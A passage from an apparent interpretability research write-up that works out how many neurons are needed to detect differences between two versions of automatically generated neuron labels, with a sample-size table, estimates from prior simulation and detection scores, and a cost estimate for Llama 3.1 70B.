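Because both versions label the same neurons, the analysis can use the difference between their scores on each one. If s is the standard deviation of these differences and d is the average difference worth detecting, the number of neurons needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)²

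The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. With s = 0.10 and d = 0.02, n is 7.85 × 25, or about 196 neurons. The table shows how quickly the required number of neurons grows for smaller differences and noisier scores.

| Average difference to detect | Neurons needed if s = 0.10 | Neurons needed if s = 0.20 |
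|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 785 |
| 0.01 | 785 | 3,140 |

The results of van der Ben and colleagues give a rough estimate of s. If we treat the agreement between their two explainers' scores as a correlation, the paired differences for Pythia have a standard deviation of about 0.17 for simulation and 0.04 for detection. Finding a difference of 0.02 would then take about 550 neurons with simulation and 30 with detection. Needing fewer neurons doesn't make detection the better test, because its scores varied much less between features, so a difference of 0.02 is larger relative to that variation.

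Having each version label the same neurons saves a lot of work. If each version labelled a different random set, detecting the same difference by simulation would take about 1,280 neurons per version.

Testing whether thinking helps more when the prompt includes near misses requires a larger sample, because it compares the difference thinking makes with near misses in the prompt to the difference it makes without them. If each difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the two are independent, detecting a gap of 0.02 between them takes about 392 neurons.

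The researchers should also avoid testing only neurons whose direct labels scored badly. Some of those low scores would be due to chance, so a second label would probably score better even if the same model wrote it without reasoning first.

Cost probably doesn't explain why nobody has run such a test. At the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 70B, simulating 100 passages for each of two labels on 550 neurons would cost about $40.
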